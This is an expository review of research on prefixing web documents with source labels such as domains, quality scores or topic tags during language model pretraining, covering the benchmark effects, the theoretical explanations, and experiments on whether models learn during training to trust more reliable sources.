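Web corpora come from millions of sites, too many to tag by hand, but most corpora store each page's address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the domain part of the address, such as en.wikipedia.org, as the label. Their method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), puts each document's domain before its text for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on the text alone.

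In the main experiment, the researchers trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on text from DCLM, an open corpus whose quality filter favours clear explanations. They tested the models without labels on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt (five-shot).

| Training | Tokens | Average score (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 | 13.2 |
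| Standard, after filtering the data again | 160 billion | 56.0 | 13.3 |
| Standard, more data | 240 billion | 56.7 | 12.9 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 | 13.3 |

MeCo matched a standard model trained on 50% more data, with almost no extra computation. But it was no better at predicting ordinary text without labels, as measured by perplexity. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments with artificial grammars, where labels lowered the average loss only if the model also received them at test time.

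MeCo's scores on the ten benchmarks rose by a net total of 10 points, and two benchmarks account for 8.5 of those points. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 46.0 to 51.2, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5. Three scores fell, including those for questions about social situations and handling physical objects.

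Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other model sizes and corpora.

| Parameters | Corpus | Standard: average | MeCo: average | Standard: TruthfulQA | MeCo: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
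| 1.6 billion | C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

The average rose in all six comparisons, and so did the OpenBookQA score. This consistency matters because the researchers trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they took a standard model that was 90% trained and finished training it three times, each time on different text. The three averages had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but fully separate runs would probably differ more because these three shared most of their training.

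The TruthfulQA gain is much less convincing. It appeared on all three corpora at 1.6 billion parameters, but the score fell at 600 million and 3 billion and hardly changed at 8 billion, where the model saw only half as much text as the others. A higher score also doesn't always mean a better model. The standard 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1 after its first 16 billion tokens and 35.2 at the end, although it had improved on nearly everything else. These results don't show that source labels make a model more truthful.

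### Why the cooldown is necessary

A model that has always seen labels does badly without them. When Gao and colleagues left out the cooldown, the average score fell to 50.3, more than five points below standard training. Most of the drop came from two benchmarks. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, fell from 42.7 to 28.8, not far above random guessing. The same model had the highest TruthfulQA score in this comparison, 41.0, which is another reason not to rely on that benchmark alone.

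Unlabelled documents can be mixed in throughout training instead of coming last. A model trained this way, with 10% of its documents unlabelled, averaged 56.4, close to MeCo's 56.7. Lengthening MeCo's cooldown, the final unlabelled phase, to 20% of training made no real difference, and at 30% the average fell to 56.2.

Labels may also help a model distinguish neighbouring documents. Packing often puts several unrelated documents into one training sequence, and a model processing one document can normally attend to the earlier ones. Gao and colleagues blocked this in their main experiments. When they allowed it, the standard model's score fell from 55.7 to 55.0, while MeCo's stayed almost level at 56.6.

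### Choosing an address for the question

A model trained with labels can also be given one when it answers, which is called conditional inference. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, without trying several and picking the best. This raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. The made-up sites were not in the training data, so the model must have used the words in their names.

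The choice of address can matter more in zero-shot tests, where the prompt has no worked examples. The researchers compared factmonster.com, a trivia site, with 4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

| Address in front of the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
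| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The gap of 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA is large for a one-line change to the prompt. The model may have learned to associate one site with more accurate text than the other. Part of the gain may also come from register, since a trivia site contains many short factual questions with answers, much like the benchmark. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a trivia site full of errors with an accurate source in another register, such as a medical journal.

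### A study that found less

Fan and colleagues tested several kinds of label in the same set-up, training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They randomly mixed labelled text (90%) with unlabelled text (10%). The labels were the page's full web address, its educational score rounded to 3, 4 or 5, or one of 576 combinations of WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats.

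Of the labels tested, only the document's URL sped up training. A model trained with URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match the average five-shot score that standard training reached after 100 billion.

| Label | Zero-shot average (%) | Five-shot average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
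| Address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

The benefit of the address almost disappeared when the prompt had no worked examples, and it disappeared when the researchers added other labels to the address. MeCo, which had matched the results of training on 50% more data in the original study, gave no gain here.

Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, models and testing software could explain the failed reproduction. Gao and colleagues also trained on 60% more tokens and with a learning rate ten times as high, so each training step changed the model much more. Both teams agree that addresses can speed up learning in some form. But if the benefit of a cooldown schedule depends on details like these, a developer would need a trial run to find out whether it helps.

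Topic and format labels were more useful for steering. When Fan and colleagues put a fitting label in front of the benchmark questions, the five-shot average of the model trained with topic and format labels rose from 46.7 to 47.5. They also tried a stronger method, in which the model scores each candidate for the next token once with the label and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

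$$\ell=\ell_{\text{without}}+\gamma\,(\ell_{\text{with}}-\ell_{\text{without}}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the score of a candidate token. At $\gamma=1$ the label has its ordinary effect, and above 1 it has more.

The researchers had their models continue 50 openings about health and 50 about history, and GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10. The average rating of the health texts rose from 8.0 to 9.1 with the topic "Health", the format "Knowledge Article" and $\gamma=1.5$. The average for the history texts rose from 5.4 to 7.2 with the matching label. A standard model with the same labels and $\gamma$ reached only 7.7 and 6.0, so training with labels made the steering work better. But the ratings mix accuracy with relevance and fluency, and the label included the topic, which may explain much of the improvement.

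Changing only the format had a subtler effect. After the opening "Paris is known for", the format "News Article" produced concrete details about a composer, "Personal Blog" produced more casual text, and "Spam/Ads" produced praise for the city's fairs. Strong steering can also make the text fit its labels at the expense of the facts. With the topic "Fashion & Beauty", the format "Personal Blog" and $\gamma=2$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

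### Finer labels work better

The failure of the quality and format labels could mean that this information is useless for learning, or that the labels were too coarse. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested the second possibility with the same model size and corpus. They multiplied the quality score by ten, which gave values from 25 to 50, instead of rounding it to one digit. They also had a language model describe each page's topic and format in its own words, such as "video games, forum thread". In other runs, they put the labels after the text for the model to predict.

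| Label | In front of the text (%) | After the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The model without labels again averaged 46.7. When placed before the text, both fine labels did better than their coarse versions. The fine quality score and the address both matched standard training after 60 billion tokens, and the fine description matched it after 80 billion.

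When the quality score was placed after the text, the coarse score worked better than the fine one. The model learned to predict the fine score accurately, and the researchers suspect that it specialised in this at the expense of other tasks. Their evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a document from the model's internal activity. Probes on the model trained with fine scores predicted document quality about equally well or slightly better, but topic less well.

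Combining labels again failed to help. A model trained with both the address and the fine-grained quality score learned faster at first but ended up no better than a model trained without labels. Putting the address before each document and the quality score after it gave no advantage over using the address alone.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers report averages over three runs for the labels that beat standard training, but the baseline scores are identical to those in the earlier study, so they appear to come from the same single run. As a control, the researchers also put the same five new tokens in front of nearly every training sequence, so the tokens could not carry information about any particular document. This model still averaged 47.1, only 0.2 points less than the models with fine labels in front. The researchers found that the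 model's attention to these tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents, so it may have used them to store its own assessment. Whatever the reason, part of the gain from a label may come from the extra tokens and not from the information in the label.

### Does the meaning of a label matter?

Swapped tags worked in the Chinese experiments. Gao and colleagues got a similar result on the open web when they replaced each domain with a random string, so that every page from one site had the same meaningless label.

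| Label used in MeCo | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Domain (en.wikipedia.org) | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Short description by a language model | 56.6 |
| Domain for the most common 2% of sites only | 56.3 |
| Ending only (org) | 56.2 |

The random strings worked as well as the real domains. Gao and colleagues conclude that a label helps by grouping documents, even if the label itself is meaningless. The groups have to be fairly small, since the endings alone gave only about half the gain. Labelling rare sites also helps, because labelling only the most common 2% of sites, which supply 65% of the documents, was clearly worse than labelling everything.

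A model can still learn about sources when random strings replace their names. Every page labelled with the string for "Wikipedia" is still a Wikipedia page, so the model can learn that this label goes with neutral prose and footnotes. The same applies to the swapped tags in the Chinese corpus. However, the model gets no help from the name itself, which it needs for sites it has rarely or never seen, so a made-up address such as factquizmaster.com could hardly steer a model trained on random strings.

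The two teams also disagree on which part of an address helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the domain did as well as the full address. In *Beyond URLs*, the benchmark score was 47.2 with the domain alone, 46.9 with the part after it and 47.7 with the full address. The part after the domain often summarises the page (for example, "magnesium-for-sleep"), so the model can copy words from it. Copying made the training loss fall almost as fast as with the full address but did little for the benchmark scores, so a falling loss is poor evidence that the model learns anything from a label.

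### What this means for register

The 24 format labels are the closest thing to genre in these experiments, and in their coarse form they didn't speed up learning. One reason they left no trace in the loss is simple arithmetic. For an ideal predictor, a label can't save more bits per document than the label itself contains. With 576 combinations of topic and format, that is at most

$$\log_2 576\approx 9.2\ \text{bits}.$$

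Spread over a document of 1,000 tokens, this would lower perplexity by about 0.6%, a change almost invisible on a training curve. A real model is not an ideal predictor, so a label could still help it learn faster, but the benchmark scores showed no sign of this either.

FineWeb-Edu may have been a poor corpus for this test. Its filter had already removed many product pages and comment sections, so the documents varied less in format. The filter also limited the coarse quality score to 3, 4 or 5. Format labels might be more informative on an unfiltered corpus, where encyclopedia entries and advertisements about magnesium are both common.

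None of these experiments isolates the effect of register. Both the coarse labels and the fine descriptions combined topic with format. Gao and colleagues prompted for genre and source as well as topic, and typical labels were "gaming forum" and "technology leader biography", although these short descriptions are often called topics. A direct test would train one model with only format labels, one with only topic labels and one with labels for random groups of the same sizes.

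Some indirect evidence suggests that labels affect how a model represents style. *Beyond URLs* used probes to identify which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article. The probes performed best on the models trained with URLs or with fine-grained descriptions of topic and format, and worst on the standard model. An author's style differs from register, but both show in wording and grammar.

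### News from several countries, and a released model

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether labels help a model answer questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. The researchers trained models on 42 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the address, country and continent in front of each article. They then asked 1,700 such questions twice, naming a different country each time, and counted how often the model's preference shifted towards the local answer both times.

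Models trained with and without labels received the same information about the country when they answered. Training with labels raised the rate of correct shifts from 6.0% to 7.8% at one billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% at three billion. The benefit grew with size, though increasing the size raised the rate far more than adding labels did. Accuracy on these questions also rose, by 6.7 points in the smaller model and 9.2 points in the larger one. But in that comparison the models trained without labels received no information about the country when they answered, so training with labels may account for only part of these gains.

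The address alone provided nearly all the improvement in predicting news text, and the country and continent names added little. This fits the earlier finding that fine labels work better than coarse ones. But labels could not replace missing data. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out all the news from one continent, the models predicted text from that continent less well, with or without labels.

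At least one much larger released model has used metadata conditioning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the AI company StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters, with 11 billion active per token. StepFun trained it on 17.2 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as in the main MeCo experiment. Each training example began with a readable label giving its type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, subject area and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun trained the model to predict the label as well as the text. It then left the label out of the loss, assuming the model had learned to use it.

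StepFun cites earlier research to justify the labels, and its description of the method includes no comparison with an unlabelled run. The model's good benchmark results therefore can't be attributed to the labels. But StepFun's decision to use them does show that source labels are practical at a scale where developers would be reluctant to risk a training run.

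## Why do source labels help in some cases and hurt in others?

A source label gives a model information that it would otherwise have to infer from the text. Labels make it easier for the model to learn the style of each source, but they give it less practice at recognising a source on its own. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how much text the model sees before it has to answer. The clearest evidence comes from artificial languages, and the results of experiments on web pages are only partly consistent with it.

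### The hidden source

A model trained on bare text has to treat the source as unknown. Its prediction is in effect an average over possible sources:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_s p(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)\,p(s\mid x_{<t}).$$

The first factor is the probability of the next token if the text comes from source $s$. The second is the probability of that source, given the text so far. Castillo and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences that sound like Reddit make Reddit a more probable source and can shift everything the model writes next. A label fixes $s$, so the second factor drops out.

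Suppose a corpus has two equally common sources, research articles and transcribed conversations, and the model is given an article. Each cue, such as a noun in front of another noun, is 1.2 times as likely in an article as in a conversation. After one cue, the odds that the text is an article are 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55%. After twenty independent cues, the odds are $1.2^{20}$, or about 38 to 1, a probability of 97%.

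Now the model reaches a verb followed by a that-clause. By Biber's figures, academic writers keep the word "that" 94% of the time and speakers in conversation 14%. An ideal model would make these predictions:

| Evidence about the source | Confidence in "research article" | Probability of "that" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 54% |
| One cue | 55% | 58% |
| Five cues | 71% | 71% |
| Twenty cues | 97% | 92% |
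| Label | 100% | 94% |

The label adds 40 percentage points at the start of the document but only two after twenty cues. Castillo and colleagues make the same point in terms of information. On average, a label can lower the best achievable loss only by the information it adds about the coming text beyond what the earlier text provides. This reduction can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about the source, which is one bit at the start of the example and 0.17 bits after twenty cues. Real cues overlap and are sometimes misleading, so a model would usually need more of them.

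The idea that language models infer something hidden about a document became influential through research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then continues "Marie Curie was". The examples suggest a series of short biographies, so a nationality should come next. The researchers proved for a simple artificial language that a model with perfect knowledge of its training data will settle on the right hidden concept as examples accumulate, if that concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account to methods that steer a model by changing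 its internal activity.

There is also some direct evidence that models represent the kind of text they are reading. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), simple probes could identify a text's genre from the internal activity of Mistral-7B, and did so better in deeper layers. But the study covers one model and two datasets, and the probes' accuracy depended heavily on the dataset.

If every training document had a label, the loss would never penalise a model for guessing the source badly. MeCo's cooldown gives the model practice at guessing the source at the end of training, which may be why leaving it out hurt performance so much. Castillo and colleagues include this practice from the start by also training their model to predict the features of the next passage. When nobody steers the model, it uses its own predictions in place of a label.

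### An artificial language with known sources

Nobody knows exactly what a model has to infer from real web pages, so Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues generated their own texts for *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*. Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, a program replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, using one of that round's two rule sets. A coin toss picks the rule set for the whole text. The five tosses give 32 possible grammars, and the finished text is 32 to 243 symbols long.

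The labels reveal the results of the tosses. The researchers trained 12-layer models with labels for no rounds, the first round, the first three rounds or all five. Only half of the training texts had labels. Filler tokens replaced any missing labels so that every model had the same number of tokens in front of the text.

Labels lowered the average loss only when the models also received them at test time, but then the improvement was large. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real news, where models with labels in both training and testing had the lowest perplexity on each continent's articles. StepFun justified the labels for *Step 3.5 Flash* by arguing that they reduce uncertainty about the text that follows, but in the artificial language the models had this advantage only when the labels were present.

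Higuchi and colleagues then used probes to test whether a model's internal activity contained the results of the tosses. After five symbols, probes did much better on the unlabelled model than on the models trained with three or five levels of labels, where they did about as well as random guessing. The gap had mostly closed after 50 to 100 symbols.

Each model also continued the beginning of a text, and the table shows the share of the resulting texts that were grammatical.

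| Symbols in the prompt | No labels | One level | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Three levels of labels reduced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.07 with five-symbol prompts but raised it from 0.82 to 0.88 with 25-symbol prompts. The gain is about twice the reported margin of either score. One level of labels did almost no harm with short prompts and gave the same gain as three levels with 25 symbols, while five levels never clearly helped.

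### The proposed explanation and a problem with it

Higuchi and colleagues explain the results by splitting the model's guess about the grammar $G$ into two steps:

$$p(G\mid x)=\sum_j p(G\mid x,j)\,p(j\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $j$ stands for the labels. The model first has to infer the labels from the prompt, then use them to narrow down the grammar. Labelled training texts make the second step easier to learn but give no practice in the first. With a long prompt, the first step is easy anyway, so the model benefits from having learned the second step well. With a short prompt, it gets the first step wrong and its better knowledge of each grammar is of little use.

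This fits the probes and the grammar scores, but not all of the loss measurements. If labelled training makes a model worse at recognising the grammar after five symbols, the model should also be worse at predicting the next symbol. Yet at that position, the loss without labels was 0.8867 for the unlabelled model and 0.8866 for the model trained with all five levels. Their grammatical accuracy was 0.81 and 0.00, respectively. Higuchi and colleagues argue that improvement in one step offsets decline in the other, but it would be surprising if the two cancelled this exactly at every position they checked. Part of the explanation may be that one wrong symbol can make a whole text ungrammatical while hardly changing the average loss.

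Under the paper's grammar score, a text counts as correct even if it combines rules from both sets in the same round. A high score therefore shows that a model writes valid text, but not that it has identified the prompt's grammar and kept to it.

### What carries over to web pages

The labels in the artificial language are the rules that produced the text, as Fan and colleagues point out, while web metadata, such as a URL, captures only part of what shapes a page. The artificial texts also contain no facts, so the experiment can't show whether labels help a model learn facts. The prompt lengths are a poor guide to other text, because five arbitrary symbols reveal little about the grammar, while the three words "FOR IMMEDIATE RELEASE" identify a press release.

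The direction of the effect carries over to some extent. Fan and colleagues trained seven labelled models on web text, and six of them did better relative to the unlabelled model when prompts had five worked examples than when they had none. But the differences were small, and most of these models only matched the unlabelled model even with the examples. Worked examples also show a model the form of the expected answer, so the extra prompt length may not be the only reason for the difference.

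The evidence from probes is harder to reconcile. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues tested how well probes could identify a page's topic, quality or author from the model's activity at about the hundredth token. The unlabelled model did worst on all three. By that point in the artificial language, labelled models had only caught up with unlabelled ones, but on real text they were ahead. Fan and colleagues did not test much shorter passages, where Higuchi and colleagues found the harm. Running the same probes after five or ten words would show whether that harm also occurs on web text.

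Higuchi and colleagues advise developers not to give a model more metadata than it could infer from a typical prompt. Taken literally, this advice would rule out web addresses, since a model could hardly infer one site among millions from a question about magnesium. Yet full addresses were the most useful labels in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Register labels should be much safer by this rule, because a sentence or two often reveals whether someone is chatting, selling or giving instructions. But they should also help the model less, because it can infer the register from the text itself.

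### Learning with help that later disappears

Labels might also help a model learn more from each text. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) studied training in which helpful material comes before each example but, like a source label, doesn't count towards the loss. Their task was a kind of cipher with five stages, each with its own phrasebook. Each stage shifts a string of characters by one place, then uses the phrasebook to replace each pair of characters with another pair. The model has to produce the final string without writing down the intermediate steps.

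Researchers first trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with many random phrasebooks in its prompt. They then trained it on one fixed set, showing it the relevant entries at first and gradually leaving out more of them. The model learned to work without the phrasebooks from about a tenth as many examples as a model that saw only inputs and outputs. But training failed if the model skipped the first stage, if the entries were wrong, or if the researchers never left any out. The model memorised an entry only if leaving it out increased the loss.

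Zhu and colleagues also proved that the advantage can be exponential. With $d$ phrasebooks and alphabets of $n$ characters, ordinary training needs an amount of data that grows at least as fast as

$$n^{\Omega(d)},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ means at least some constant times $d$. With the phrasebooks and a suitable schedule for removing them, an amount on the order of $n^6 d\log d$ is enough. The reason is that when only one entry is missing, the model's error points clearly to that entry, but when many are missing, it could come from any of them.

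This result rests on strong assumptions. The second bound applies to a simplified stand-in for a language model, trained by a search procedure. The proof for gradient descent, which real training uses, covers only two phrasebooks. The experiments also started from a pretrained model that could already use the help, whereas a new model has to learn what a label means. More importantly, a label such as "encyclopedia" contains none of the facts in the article, unlike a phrasebook, which contains the knowledge the model needs. The part of the result most likely to apply to source labels is the need to leave them out some of the time.

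### What the rival explanations predict for register

Gao and colleagues say they do not know exactly why labels help, but their results with random strings suggest that grouping documents is enough. If so, a meaningless code would work as well as the register label "forum", and a label's value would depend on how much its documents have in common. Pages from one website often share a publisher, a subject and a layout, while a label such as "personal blog" covers millions of unrelated writers. This would explain why coarse format labels did so little, and suggests that "patients' forum" would work better than "forum".

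A more specific hypothesis is that the model learns to give more weight to useful groups. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides the main support, showing that marking useful texts with a special token helped models store their facts despite a large amount of junk. If the hypothesis is right, register labels should help most in an unfiltered corpus, where they separate encyclopedia entries from product lists, and mainly on factual questions. Gao and colleagues' results offer little support for this. MeCo should have helped clearly more on C4, the weakest of their three corpora, than on DCLM, the best, but the gains were about the same. However, all three corpora had already been through some filtering.

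Gao and colleagues' other hypothesis is that labels lead the model to organise what it learns more clearly, without it having to identify which groups are useful. If so, register labels should make register easier to detect in the model's internal activity, even when no label is present. *Beyond URLs* found a similar effect for topic. Its probes detected topics more easily in the model trained with coarse labels than in the unlabelled model, but the coarse labels did not raise benchmark scores. This suggests that better organisation alone isn't enough to improve a model's answers.

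*A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on several labelled sources gives a better guarantee of accuracy than training on one, if the sources are similar enough and the model is flexible enough. Encyclopedia entries and forum posts may well be similar enough, since they share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This gives a reason to expect that a model trained on text organised by register will share what it learns between registers instead of learning each one separately. But the theory doesn't explain the gains from labels, because it compares many sources with one, not labelled text with unlabelled text.

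These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for facts that appear only in registers with little else worth learning. Suppose a dosage is stated only on product pages, which otherwise contain little useful information. If the model gives more weight to useful registers, adding register labels should make it less likely to remember that dosage. The explanations based on grouping and better organisation give no reason to expect such a loss. A developer could test this by inserting invented facts into different registers and training one model with labels and one without.

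## Can models learn in training which sources to believe?

In small experiments, models have learned to believe one source over another, depending on how well each agreed with the rest of the training text. The experiments used invented facts, random strings, made-up source names and artificial styles, but none used natural registers.

Believing a source differs from imitating it or storing its claims. Suppose an encyclopedia entry lists 100 milligrams of magnesium in a certain tablet and a shop's page lists 300. A model can imitate the shop if it can write a convincing product page. It has stored the shop's claim if it completes the shop's sentence with "300". It believes the shop if it answers "300" when someone asks about the tablet without mentioning a source. Weighing a source named in the prompt is a separate skill, and models can be bad at it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026),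 two models shifted towards a source's advice even when the prompt gave the source's reliability as 0%.

Researchers say that a model has "internalised" a statement if training has led it to treat the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would send a tourist who wanted to see the tower to Rome.

### One tag that is always right and one that is always wrong

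*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a source's record changes how much a model later internalises from it. The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people an alias, a random string such as "xyz". The training text contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra, with "qwerty" as a tag that stands for the source.

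The training text also contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as a question asking what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Each definition and each question was a separate document, so the model had to connect them itself. Each person had six questions, about gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced most dates with a decade or century so that a date alone would not identify the person.

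They trained Pythia 2.8B, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

| Stage | Definitions in the training text | Questions and answers in the training text | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag, always fits the answers | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | Unreliable tag, never fits the answers | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | None | Yes | 800 |
| 2 | Reliable tag | No | 320 |
| 2 | Unreliable tag | No | 320 |
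| 2 | New tag | No | 320 |

If a definition with the unreliable tag said that abc was Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else. The second stage had only definitions, all for new aliases and new people, so the tag was the model's only clue to which definitions were right.

The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The model's answers fitted the definitions more often for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. They ran the experiment 20 times with fresh tags, aliases and groups of people, so the particular strings cannot explain the difference. The paper shows the size of the difference only in charts and calls such differences "small but significant".

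The model predicted both kinds of definition about equally well during training. It had therefore learned the wording of both, but relied on one kind more when answering questions. This is good evidence that a model can store a statement without fully believing it.

However, the model still partly relied on the definitions tagged as unreliable, even though they were always wrong. In the first stage, its answers to held-out questions were slightly worse with these definitions than with no definitions at all.

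### Less reliable tags and a tag the model had never seen

Real sources are rarely right or wrong every time, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When both tags were right half the time, it made no difference which one was used. The difference between the tags' effects grew as one tag became more reliable and the other less so.

At 95% reliability, the model relied more on the good tag's wrong definitions than on the bad tag's right ones, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. A model trained on web pages might similarly rely more on an encyclopedia's rare error than on a forum user's correct statement.

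The researchers also asked the model directly for the name behind each alias. It got fewer of these questions right overall, but the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger. The model did best on definitions with the new tag, which it had never seen in the first stage. The researchers say they cannot explain this. The model may have mainly learned to distrust the unreliable tag rather than to trust the reliable one. But when the researchers trained a model on both stages at once, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

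This result matters for source labels because a web corpus contains many sites with only a few pages. If a model treats an unfamiliar source as at least as credible as one with a good record, someone who wants to spread a falsehood could register a new domain.

### Where the effect appears

The effect first became noticeable in the Pythia model with one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. This may just be because larger models have learned more about the people named in the definitions. A model can detect that a definition of abc as Socrates is wrong only if it has already learned roughly where and when Socrates lived.

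Word order also mattered. The standard order was tag, alias, person. When the person came before the alias, the model did very badly when asked directly who an alias was, and the effect disappeared. This fits the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the tag came last (alias, person, tag), the effect was weak on ordinary questions and absent when the researchers asked for the name. So a source label probably has to come before the text to influence what the model believes.

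Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect again in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models and a second dataset about films and books, where it seemed smaller on ordinary questions. They also report it for T5-3B, an older type of model, but they are less confident in the appendix, where they call one T5 result unclear because accuracy was falling. On the film and book data, T5 seemed to show no effect in either stage of the two-stage experiment. A small model trained from scratch on an artificial number task showed a weak but statistically clear effect, so a model doesn't need to be trained on web text first.

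### Why would a tag change what a model learns?

The first explanation is that the model learns what the tags mean. After the first stage, one tag means roughly "is" and the other "is not", so the second stage contains statements such as "qwe is not Marie Curie". In a summary of the research, Krasheninnikov objects that this doesn't explain why the tags' meaning changes how the model updates during training, since the model could use that meaning just to interpret text in a prompt. The researchers tested the explanation by training a model only on the second stage, with the words "is" and "is not" as tags. Questions asking for a name showed that the model had learned more from the "is" statements, but questions about facts such as the person's country did not.

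Another explanation is that the model stores both kinds of definition but retrieves only the reliable kind when it answers. If so, a model answering a question about an alias might have some internal record of which tag had defined it. The researchers looked for this record with probes, but in the standard word order the probes couldn't detect which tag had defined an alias, even though the effect was present. The model therefore probably doesn't check the tag when it answers, though it might still retrieve facts only from where it stores reliable definitions.

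The explanation with the most support concerns the training updates themselves. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition, which shows how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and $g_q$ the gradient for a question and answer about the same alias. After a small step of plain gradient descent on the definition, with step size $\eta$, the loss on the question changes by about

$$\Delta L_q\approx-\eta\,(g_d\cdot g_q).$$

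If the gradients for a definition and a question about it point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition's wording without changing its answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients for the second-stage definitions before training on them. The definition and question gradients were better aligned when the definitions had the reliable tag, so the first stage had already changed what the model would learn from definitions with each tag.

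The cause of the alignment is less clear. Earlier theory suggests that training on small batches of text favours aligned gradients, and the effect weakened as batches grew. It almost vanished when each batch contained nearly the whole dataset, but the model's overall performance also fell, so the test doesn't establish whether small batches cause the alignment.

### Two news sources that disagree

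In the tag experiment, the two sources described different people and never contradicted each other. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when sources disagree. They invented 60 chatbots and gave each one two conflicting descriptions, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For example, one source might say that a chatbot answers in German and the other that it gives a country's calling code.

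For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with either TechNews or BusinessNews. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and asked it what the other 20 chatbots do. The model had seen only the two conflicting descriptions of each of these. The table gives averages over five training runs.

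| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was 75% reliable, a model that copied the proportions in its training text would have chosen it 75% of the time. GPT-3 chose it 92% of the time, which is close to the best strategy of always following the source with the better record. The effect is also much clearer than in the tag experiment, perhaps because the model had to choose between two answers.

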